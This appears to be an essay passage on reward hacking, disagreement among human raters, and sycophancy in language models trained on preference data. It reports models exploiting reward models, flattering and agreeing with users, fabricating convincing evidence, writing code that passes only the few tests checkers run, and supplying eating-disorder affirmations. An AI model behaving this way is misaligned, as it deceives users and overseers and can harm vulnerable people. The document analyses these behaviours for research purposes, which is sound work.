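Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, use an LLM to write the missing rules as training reveals them. Their reward comes from an ordinary reward model, but each penalty has the form of a negative rubric criterion. Every five steps, an LLM called GLM 5.2 reads 32 of the generator's responses with their scores, and can propose one new penalty for a flaw that the reward model seems to reward. A smaller LLM then checks every response against the current list:

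$$r_t(x,y) = r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - 0.5 \times (\text{number of penalties triggered})$$

A reply that scores 1.2 and triggers two penalties gets 0.2. If no response triggers a penalty any more, it drops off the list.

They tried this on counselling and story writing. With the reward model alone, 60% of the counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". The generator's score on MindEval, a counselling benchmark with simulated patients and ratings from 1 to 6, peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. Adding penalties raised the peak to 3.92 and the final score to 3.80.

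Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the reward model by adding about 15,000 comparisons in which a response without the penalized flaws beat one with them. Its accuracy on test comparisons barely changed, and a new generator hacked it again, mostly in different ways. This fits Mahmoud and colleagues' point that nobody can list everything to avoid.

The researchers prompt GLM 5.2 to report only flaws that definitely make a reply worse and to leave out "genuine quality, neutral style", but the prompt defines neither term. GLM 5.2 therefore uses its own idea of a good reply to separate a scorer's strengths from its errors. The researchers also supply part of that standard by listing typical hacks in the prompt, including excessive length, several questions at once and formulaic openings. Several of the penalties GLM 5.2 proposed match the list.

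Some of its choices are easy to accept, such as penalizing garbled text in the middle of a story. A more debatable one penalizes a counsellor for introducing an observation with words like "tell me if this misses the mark". GLM 5.2 describes this as a self-protective disclaimer, but another counsellor might see it as leaving the patient room to disagree.

A solver's correctness flaw shows up in a single answer, but Baldo and colleagues say that an opening such as "Okay" is harmless in one reply and a flaw only when most replies use it. The smaller LLM sees one reply at a time, so it has to penalize each harmless "Okay" to prevent overuse.

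The benchmark results support the penalties, but they are not very independent evidence. GLM 5.2 also rated the MindEval conversations, though two other LLMs confirmed the advantage. Late in training, it was 0.45 points by GLM 5.2's ratings and 0.46 and 0.64 by theirs. Half of the 0.45 comes from one of MindEval's five scales, which rates whether replies sound natural and avoid repeated phrases, much as the penalties do. The advantage averages about 0.3 on the other four scales.

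The counselling reward model was trained on annotations by clinical psychologists, so each penalty lets an LLM override something the reward model learned from them. The penalty corrects a mistake if the reward model inferred the psychologists' preference wrongly, but if they really did prefer a counsellor who asks to be corrected, it replaces their judgement with the LLM's. Baldo and colleagues could find out which is true by showing the psychologists pairs of replies that differ only in the penalized feature.

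## Answers on which human raters disagree

Asking the psychologists would be a good test of GLM 5.2's penalties if they all agreed, but raters often disagree. Some disagreements come from lapses of attention, but others would remain however careful the raters were, and in those cases human judgement doesn't supply a single right score.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, trace the lasting disagreements to questions that are ambiguous or vague. An ambiguous question has more than one reasonable reading. For example, when asked whether "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory, an American may think of fans of the Green Bay Packers football team and say no, while a Dutch rater may think of a wartime slur and say yes. A question is vague when raters aren't told where to draw the line, such as how helpful a reply has to be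 to count as "helpful". In both cases, more than one answer can be correct, a condition called *rating indeterminacy*.

### What a forced choice hides

To validate an LLM judge, researchers usually have several people choose one label for each item, take the most common label as the right answer, and count how often the judge's label matches it. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, argue that this can favour the wrong judge. They contrast the forced choice with a *response set*, in which a rater marks every label that seems reasonable.

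Suppose ten raters have to say whether a reply to the used-car question is helpful, and six choose "yes" and four "no". The votes could be the same whether each rater accepts only the label they chose, or all ten would accept either label and picked one because they had to.

Suppose Judge A accepts both labels but picks "no" when forced to choose one, while Judge B accepts only "yes". To compare judges with people, Guerdan and colleagues record the share of raters who accept each label, do the same for the judge, and add up the squared differences, so a total of zero means a perfect match.

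| Standard | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label, "yes" | wrong | right |
| Each rater accepts only the chosen label (shares 0.6 and 0.4) | 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 | 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32 |
| All ten raters accept both labels (shares 1 and 1) | 0 | 0² + 1² = 1 |

The majority label favours Judge B whichever kind of raters these are. If all ten raters accept both labels, Judge A agrees with them completely, but the usual test still marks Judge A wrong.

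Collecting more votes of the same kind wouldn't help. In an earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), the researchers break the votes down as

$$O = F\,(E\,\theta^*)$$

Here θ* gives the share of raters who would, on careful reflection, accept each possible set of labels (a "response set"). E adds their careless mistakes, F describes how they pick one label from a set, and O is the resulting split of votes, which is all the researcher sees. When raters have no label for "either would do", infinitely many distributions over response sets fit the same votes. Choosing among them requires outside information, as does choosing among Armstrong and Mindermann's pairs of planners and rewards.

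Unlike a planner, a rater can answer a further question. Guerdan and colleagues recommend adding a "maybe" or "tie" label with clear instructions for its use or, failing that, asking for response sets. A developer who already has a large collection of forced choices can recover much of the missing information by collecting both a forced choice and a response set for each item in a small sample. In their experiments, 100 of these paired ratings worked almost as well as knowing exactly how raters pick from their sets.

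Forcing raters to choose one label hides the other labels they would accept, which can change a decision. If 40% of raters call a comment toxic, and 30% of those who chose "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic", then 58% accept "toxic" (0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.58). A filter that removes comments when at least half the raters accept that label would keep this comment if it counted only the forced choices, but remove it if it counted every label the raters accept.

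### How much worse the chosen judge can be

The first version of the paper tested five LLMs on one dataset of online comments and found that the usual method could choose a judge that performed 34% worse than the one chosen by the paper's method. The final version tested nine LLMs on 11 rating tasks, and the largest gap was 31%.

These are worst cases, and they depend on an assumption about how human raters respond. The datasets contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had to simulate the human response sets. They varied how often a rater who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one, over the range they had measured in LLM judges. On a task about the fluency of summaries, that rate ran from 0.1 to 0.53 depending on the judge. When they set the human rate below roughly 0.2 to 0.3, the best ordinary agreement measure did nearly as well as theirs. Finding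 out where real raters fall in that range would require collecting response sets from them.

Still, the judges settled doubtful cases differently, and that alone can mislead. On the fluency task, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored best on one common measure of agreement, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the best estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo made the estimate worse by 28 percentage points, even assuming the human votes fully reflected the raters' views.

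### A reward model against its own training labels

Preference datasets for reward models are also built on forced choices. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) treated the labels in one such dataset as correct and examined where a reward model disagreed with them. The dataset, from Anthropic, has 160,800 pairs of conversations, and in each pair a person marked the more helpful or less harmful one. The researchers compared the reward model, which came from the open-source project OpenAssistant, with an earlier version that had not been trained on these pairs.

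Training raised the reward model's agreement with the labels from 57% to 74% of pairs. In the other 26%, the model gave the rejected text the higher score. These include 8% in which the earlier version had agreed with the label.

By the dataset's standard, these are all errors. But Revel and colleagues also used GPT-4 Turbo to label whether each text was helpful and whether it was harmless. Its labels favored neither text in 73% of pairs. Among the rest, they agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs that both versions of the reward model got right, but on only 34% of those that both got wrong. So when both versions disagreed with the human label and GPT-4 Turbo's labels favored one text, it was usually the one the reward model preferred.

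Revel and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguous pairs. They read some of the pairs themselves and often found the two texts indistinguishable. Ambiguity could in principle explain a lot of disagreement. If 52% of the pairs were exact ties that raters settled by tossing a coin, a scorer that judged all the other pairs perfectly would still disagree with 26% of the labels, unless it had memorised the coin tosses.

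The 73% figure doesn't make that claim a measurement. GPT-4 Turbo gave yes-or-no labels, so two helpful replies count as a tie even if one is much better. Its agreement with the reward model is also weak evidence, since two language models may share the same biases. Revel and colleagues accept that either noisy labels or a weak reward model could explain the mistakes on similar pairs.

### Two groups of readers

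Disagreement can also follow a pattern, with one group preferring what another rejects. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) found this in fiction and literary non-fiction, in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. They recruited 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing. The writers and three LLMs wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 celebrated authors, from the same instructions and sample excerpts. The researchers also trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 of these authors, using the author's complete works.

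The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own passages. The table shows how often each group chose the AI passage as better written.

| AI passage | MFA-trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| From a prompted LLM | about 27% | about 57% |
| From a copy of GPT-4o trained on the author's books | 58% | 70% |

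The figures in the first row are converted from the paper's odds ratios, 0.13 and 1.82. Each ratio is the odds that readers choose the AI passage divided by the odds that they choose the human one, so the preferences are less lopsided than the ratios may suggest.

A scorer that always prefers the prompted LLM's passage would match about 57% of the general readers' choices and 27% of the MFA-trained readers'. A generator could exploit that preference by writing like a prompted LLM, which most general readers would consider an improvement and most of the MFA-trained readers would consider a decline.

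Both groups, however, preferred the passages from the specially trained models, so a scorer that rated those passages higher would be right more often than not by either standard.

Chakrabarty and colleagues also found that the MFA-trained readers chose a prompted passage less often the more confidently an AI detector identified it as machine-written. The density of clichés explained about 16% of that effect. General readers were no less likely to choose such passages.

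General readers hardly agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.08 on prompted passages, against 0.41 for the MFA-trained readers), so it would be hasty to conclude that they like clichés. The researchers attributed the disagreement to diverse tastes. Carelessness could also have played a part, since the general readers earned about $15 an hour, while the MFA-trained readers earned $75 for ten comparisons. Or many general readers may have thought both passages were good and picked one only because the form required it. A response set would separate that last possibility from the other two.

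### A reward model trained on expert edits

A developer who sides with the experts can train a reward model to apply their standard. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, trained reward models on LLM-written paragraphs that professional writers had edited, assuming that the edited version was better. Each paragraph also had quality scores from before and after editing. They tested the models on five collections of writing comparisons, four labeled by experts and one by votes on the public website LM Arena. The table shows results on two of the five for their best model and for GPT-4o as an ordinary judge.

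| Source of the labels | Reward model trained on edits | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Writers' edits, new paragraphs | 72.6% | 37.8% |
| Public votes | 51.0% | 55.4% |

The reward model predicted editors' improvements much better than guessing, which would score 50%, but it did not detectably beat guessing on the public's votes. GPT-4o did slightly better than chance on the votes and much worse than the reward model on the edits. The two tests use different texts as well as different judges, and no system reached 60% on the public votes. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that these votes may be noisy. The votes may also follow a different standard, and a low score is consistent with either explanation.

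The reward model averaged 74.3% over all five collections, but its 99.8% on the one that compares AI text with human text raises that average. A commercial AI detector scored 100% on the same collection, so recognising machine-written text is evidently enough to do well on it. A high score there is therefore weak evidence of how well a scorer judges between two human-written passages.

In a separate study, nine professional writers ranked a first draft, a randomly chosen edited version and the edited version the reward model scored highest. The reward model's choice had the best average rank, 1.58, compared with 2.09 for the random edit and 2.26 for the draft. This is good evidence that the reward model learned the experts' standard, but it doesn't independently support the standard itself, because the researchers recruited these writers through leading MFA programmes too.

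Another experiment added 100 paragraphs by prize-winning authors to the training data and gave every one a score of 10, so a weak paragraph by a prize-winner would also have received a 10. Published paragraphs by MFA students all got 7.5, which the paper describes as a design decision.

### Who counts as a qualified critic

David Hume defended something like this deference in "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757). He thought that beauty depends on people's responses and not on the object alone, but that some responses are better than others. He proposed that the standard of taste is the joint verdict of critics who have good sense, fine perception, practice, wide experience of comparing works, and no prejudice. This gives the judged-quality view the basis it lacked. A scorer's preference for fresh phrases over clichés is sound if such critics would share it, even if most readers wouldn't.

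Hume illustrates fine perception with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's relatives taste wine from a cask. One notices a hint of leather, the other a hint of iron, and everyone laughs at them until someone empties the cask and finds a key on a leather strap at the bottom.

Without knowing who had written each passage, the MFA-trained readers tended to reject the ones that the detector flagged, so they were probably responding to something really in the text. But this agreement doesn't show that what they noticed makes the writing worse. A general reader could learn to spot every cliché in a passage and still enjoy it.

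An old objection to Hume is that someone must first say who is qualified to judge. If we recognise good critics by their liking for good books, we need to know which books are good before we can find the critics. Hume replied that whether someone has practice, good sense and freedom from prejudice is a question of fact, which people can investigate even when they disagree about the answer.

Practice is fairly easy to establish. Chakrabarty and colleagues treat an MFA as a sign of good judgement, reasoning that good writers are probably good readers, and they point to the fellowships and book contracts that some of their writers have since won. Freedom from prejudice is harder to establish. The 28 readers judged passages by members of their own group, who had similar training, and they may mistake a shared house style for quality.

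Even with complete facts about the critics, someone would still have to choose whose ratings to use. Guerdan and colleagues let the population of raters be anything from all users in a region to licensed radiologists. For reading X-rays, hardly anyone would object to choosing radiologists, because later tests and operations can show who was right. A literary magazine has reason to train its scorer on the 28 writers, and a publisher of popular novels has reason to train its scorer on the 516 general readers. They could make these different choices without either being factually mistaken about the other's readers.

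### Several acceptable answers

A question on which raters disagree can have several right answers and still have many wrong ones. Guerdan and colleagues count an answer as correct if it is correct on at least one reasonable reading of the question. For the Cheesehead sentence, both "yes" and "no" are correct by this standard. If the form also offered "the sentence threatens William", a judge that chose it would be wrong on both the American's reading and the Dutch rater's. Someone still has to decide which readings are reasonable.

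Hume also accepted that some differences in taste are not mistakes. A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, but in Hume's view anyone who ranks the minor poet John Ogilby with Milton is mistaken. Readers of fiction can disagree about plain and ornate prose and still agree that a passage which loses track of its narrator is flawed. The refusals that scored so well on Arena-Hard's creative writing section are a clearer case of error, since they satisfy neither taste.

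When raters differ only in taste, training on their votes can make a generator favor the majority's choice far more strongly than the raters did. Suppose ten raters compare a plain passage with an ornate one, and six choose the plain one, although all ten would accept either. No rater has made a mistake, but a reward model that fits these votes under the Bradley–Terry formula scores the plain passage higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A generator trained on these scores may almost stop writing ornate prose.

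A supporter of the error view would call the 0.41 an error, because the raters would have accepted both passages. A supporter of the judged-quality view might call it a harmless way to break a tie. That is fair for one answer, but less so for a generator that can no longer please a reader who likes ornate prose. If six of the raters really thought the plain passage better, the votes and the 0.41 would be the same, but both sides would have to judge the preference differently. A "tie" button would distinguish the two cases. Raters who are happy with either passage could press it, and if the developer counted each tie as half a vote for each passage, the lead would fall to zero.

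## Agreeable answers that human raters also like

A reward model can't match every rater when raters disagree. But even one that matches its raters closely may reward bad answers, because people sometimes like answers that harm them or that they would reject after checking.

Much of the evidence concerns *sycophancy*, a language model's tendency to flatter its users and to agree with them when it shouldn't.

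### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The company said this version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

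A small change in weights can be enough to do this. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 7 and a flattering one 6, while the buttons give them 5 and 8. If the buttons count for 10% of the total, the frank answer wins by 6.8 to 6.2. If they count for 30%, the flattering answer wins by 6.6 to 6.4, although neither signal has changed its opinion of either answer. (These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published the real weights in its account.)

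Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the tests that could have delayed the release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' impressions, a decision it later called wrong.

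OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, so it isn't clear how much the buttons contributed. The buttons may have worked well, since they recorded what people liked, and the people in the trial liked the new model too. OpenAI therefore needed a standard other than these reactions to call the result a mistake. Its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. The second post also cites the Model Spec, the company's written description of how its models should behave, which discourages sycophancy.

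### Agreement in preference data

Earlier evidence suggested that human raters reward agreement. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's preference dataset on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or more assertive. They then fitted a regression to predict the human choice from these features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. The effect was modest, since no feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and the raters also favoured truthful responses.

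In a second experiment, a user states one of 266 misconceptions and asks for a comment. The researchers had a model write persuasive replies that agreed with the misconception, and used a reward model to pick the best of 4,096. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored these replies above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeable reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeable reply higher 45% of the time. Crowd-workers without internet access also tended to prefer the explained correction, but became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. The misconceptions were not the workers' own, so flattery can't easily explain their choices. They probably found some of the false replies convincing.

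However, agreement isn't always a fault. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an LLM to label whether each user's claim was valid and how much each response agreed with it. For three preference datasets, the table shows how often the preferred response was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one. HH-RLHF is the Anthropic dataset.

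| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid, factual | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that people's preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate, which counts against the simple view that raters teach models to flatter. Their conclusion fits HH-RLHF and Community Alignment better than Chatbot Arena, where the largest gap in the table is for invalid moral claims. Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions, while the HH-RLHF workers only played the user. People may be more willing to reward agreement when the answer agrees with them personally, though the datasets differ in many other ways.

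A reward model can learn an error even from examples where agreeing with the user is correct. If most users in a dataset make valid claims, the model could learn to reward agreement in general, just as it could learn to reward length.

Most sycophancy may also arise before preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models on three measures of sycophancy after each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, every model already scored at least 92% as high as it did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. This is good evidence that raters aren't to blame for all sycophancy, but it doesn't show that their preferences are sound. As Sharma and colleagues point out about Claude 2,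 a reward model that strongly penalized sycophancy should have trained it out.

### What agreeable advice does to people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured both how much people like agreeable advice and how it affects them. The study first compared 11 language models with people and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often on average. When a Reddit community had judged that someone was in the wrong in a personal conflict, the models still endorsed that person's actions in 51% of cases.

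Three experiments followed, with 2,405 participants in total. In two, people imagined being in a conflict in which the Reddit community had blamed them, then read a reply that either supported them or told them they were in the wrong. One also varied whether the reply sounded warm or neutral, and the other varied whether it supposedly came from a person or an AI. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers instructed the model to treat the person's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

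The table shows how much the agreeable reply changed the average answer, compared with the disapproving one, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Rating | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, source varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| I was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| I am willing to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| The reply was of high quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
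| I would ask this adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received disapproval, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support. Participants rated advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, but the advice influenced them just as much.

A reward model trained on the quality ratings would learn to prefer the agreeable replies, and that preference would match the ratings. How bad this would be depends on whether the replies did harm. The harm is clearest in the imagined conflicts, where the participants were in the wrong by the community's standard and the agreeable reply made them less likely to see it.

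In the live chats, the researchers deliberately chose ambiguous conflicts, and everyone who talked to the disapproving model was told they were in the wrong. Some of them had presumably behaved reasonably, so they may not have owed an apology, and feeling less in the right was not an improvement for them. There was also no neutral condition, so the lower quality ratings could partly reflect a dislike of unfair criticism. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that people often took neutral replies as support. They measured people's intentions right after the conversation, so the effect on the relationships themselves is unknown.

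Participants were also bad at recognising flattery. In an earlier version of the paper, with two of the three experiments, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that people described the agreeable and disapproving models as "objective" and "fair" about equally often. A Stanford news article (2026) suggests this is because the models rarely tell users outright that they are right. For example, one user told a model that they had pretended to their girlfriend for two years to be unemployed. The model replied in measured, academic language that the behaviour seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

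### Wrong answers that pass a quick check

When a question has a known answer, researchers can check whether the answers people approve of are correct. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) did this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two models that are small and old by current standards. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training a model with a scorer that imitates people's judgements.

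One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. Readers who could see the passage had three minutes to decide whether an answer was right. The answer key came from three to five people who had no time limit. The other model wrote programs, which computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to check. The researchers tried two reward models on the reading task, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and one on votes from Chatbot Arena.

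Training made people approve more answers but barely changed how many were correct. The table shows the percentage-point increase in approval and how often people accepted wrong answers.

| Task and reward | Increase in approval | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
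| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the few tests that the students thought to run. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's, so they hadn't become lazier.

The programming scorer is a clear example of a scorer that matches its raters. It gave a program full marks for passing the two simplest tests in the dataset, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly rely on a few simple tests. Its verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with the students' verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between one student and another. The full set of tests, which determines whether a program works, had a correlation of only 0.49 with the students' verdicts, so the scorer matched the students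 better than actual correctness did. Zhou's generator fooled LLM judges in much the same way, but here the people whose judgement the scorer imitated were fooled too.

### Approval now, approval later and benefit

These studies use three standards that usually agree but can come apart:

- *Immediate approval* is what raters choose with the time and information they have.
- *Informed approval* is what the same people would choose with enough time and the relevant facts.
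- *Benefit* is what actually leaves them better off.

Suppose someone writes that £6,000 is a good price for a used car and asks what to do next. One reply congratulates the buyer and lists the paperwork. Another points out that similar cars sell for £4,500. If raters prefer the first reply and a reward model learns to score it higher, the model has made no error by the standard of immediate approval. It has made an error by the standard of informed approval if the raters would change their minds after looking up prices, and probably by the standard of benefit as well if the buyer then overpays by £1,500.

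People can also give informed approval to an answer that doesn't benefit them. The buyer may know all about the price, love the car anyway and want only the list of paperwork. The congratulations then have the buyer's informed approval, and anyone who still calls them an error has to argue that the buyer's money matters more than the buyer's wishes.

Informed approval is attractive as a standard because it leaves the judgement with the people concerned, but it is hard to measure. Wen and colleagues could estimate it because their questions had settled answers. Cheng and colleagues told the live-chat participants that the model's attitude had been assigned in advance, but only after collecting their ratings. We therefore don't know whether participants would have thought less of the flattery once they knew about it, though Cheng and colleagues suggest they might have.

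Giving raters more time doesn't fully solve the problem either. The reward model in the first row of the table of wrong answers was trained on judgments from people who had no time limit, and acceptance of wrong answers still rose by 24 percentage points.

Asking people again later has a different problem, because an answer can change the person who rates it. Participants who received support became more certain that they were right. That certainty might make them approve of the advice even more if someone asked them about it a month later. OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction would help when people get tired of flattery, but perhaps not when they come to believe it.

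### When to overrule the raters

A supporter of the judged-quality view can object that this makes it too easy to dismiss what people say they want. Ratings are at least evidence, whereas a developer could justify almost any preference of its own by claiming to know what users would want on reflection, or what is good for them. On this view, anyone who overrules the raters should give them a reason. Warmth also has value. *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026) quotes a letter to *Science* in which Shaoshuai Meng warns that less sycophantic systems may seem less empathetic and be less pleasant to use.

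That seems right, but the reason can often come from the user. Suppose the car buyer believes this model of car has never had a gearbox recall and asks the assistant to check. The assistant wrongly confirms this, and the pleased buyer gives the answer a thumbs-up. Despite that rating, the answer is an error by the buyer's own standard, because the buyer wanted to find out whether the belief was true.

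When Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers to the start of the conversation, the same Claude 2 reward model picked less sycophantic responses. The model could apparently favour truthful answers more than it did by default.

Suppose someone who has practised for months has a driving test tomorrow and asks for encouragement. A list of the learner's remaining faults would be more informative than a warm reply, but almost certainly worse. Preferring the warm reply is sound by all three standards, as long as it doesn't promise that the learner will pass. A supporter of the error view would say that a scorer which rewards warmth will also reward it when someone asks for a fact. This can happen, but it is a reason to make the preference depend on the request rather than remove it.

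The user's request doesn't always settle whether an agreeable answer is an error. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* relays a Bloomberg report about someone who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness. ChatGPT supplied them. The user had asked for this encouragement, so calling it an error means overruling a stated preference. There are good reasons to do so, since the danger is serious and the illness distorts what a person wants. Neither reason applies to the learner driver, so developers can't use this case to justify withholding encouragement in general.

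It is harder to tell what people want when they describe a quarrel to an assistant, because they may want comfort, an outside opinion or both. *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, the reply by Cheng and colleagues to Meng's letter, accepts that the right amount of agreement depends on whether the system is acting as an adviser, a neutral outsider, an editor or an assistant, and that users often expect one system to fill several of these roles. If the participants wanted an outside opinion, the flattering model didn't give them what they wanted, however highly they rated it, but their ratings deserve more weight if they wanted comfort. Asking them before the chat which they wanted would have helped distinguish these cases.
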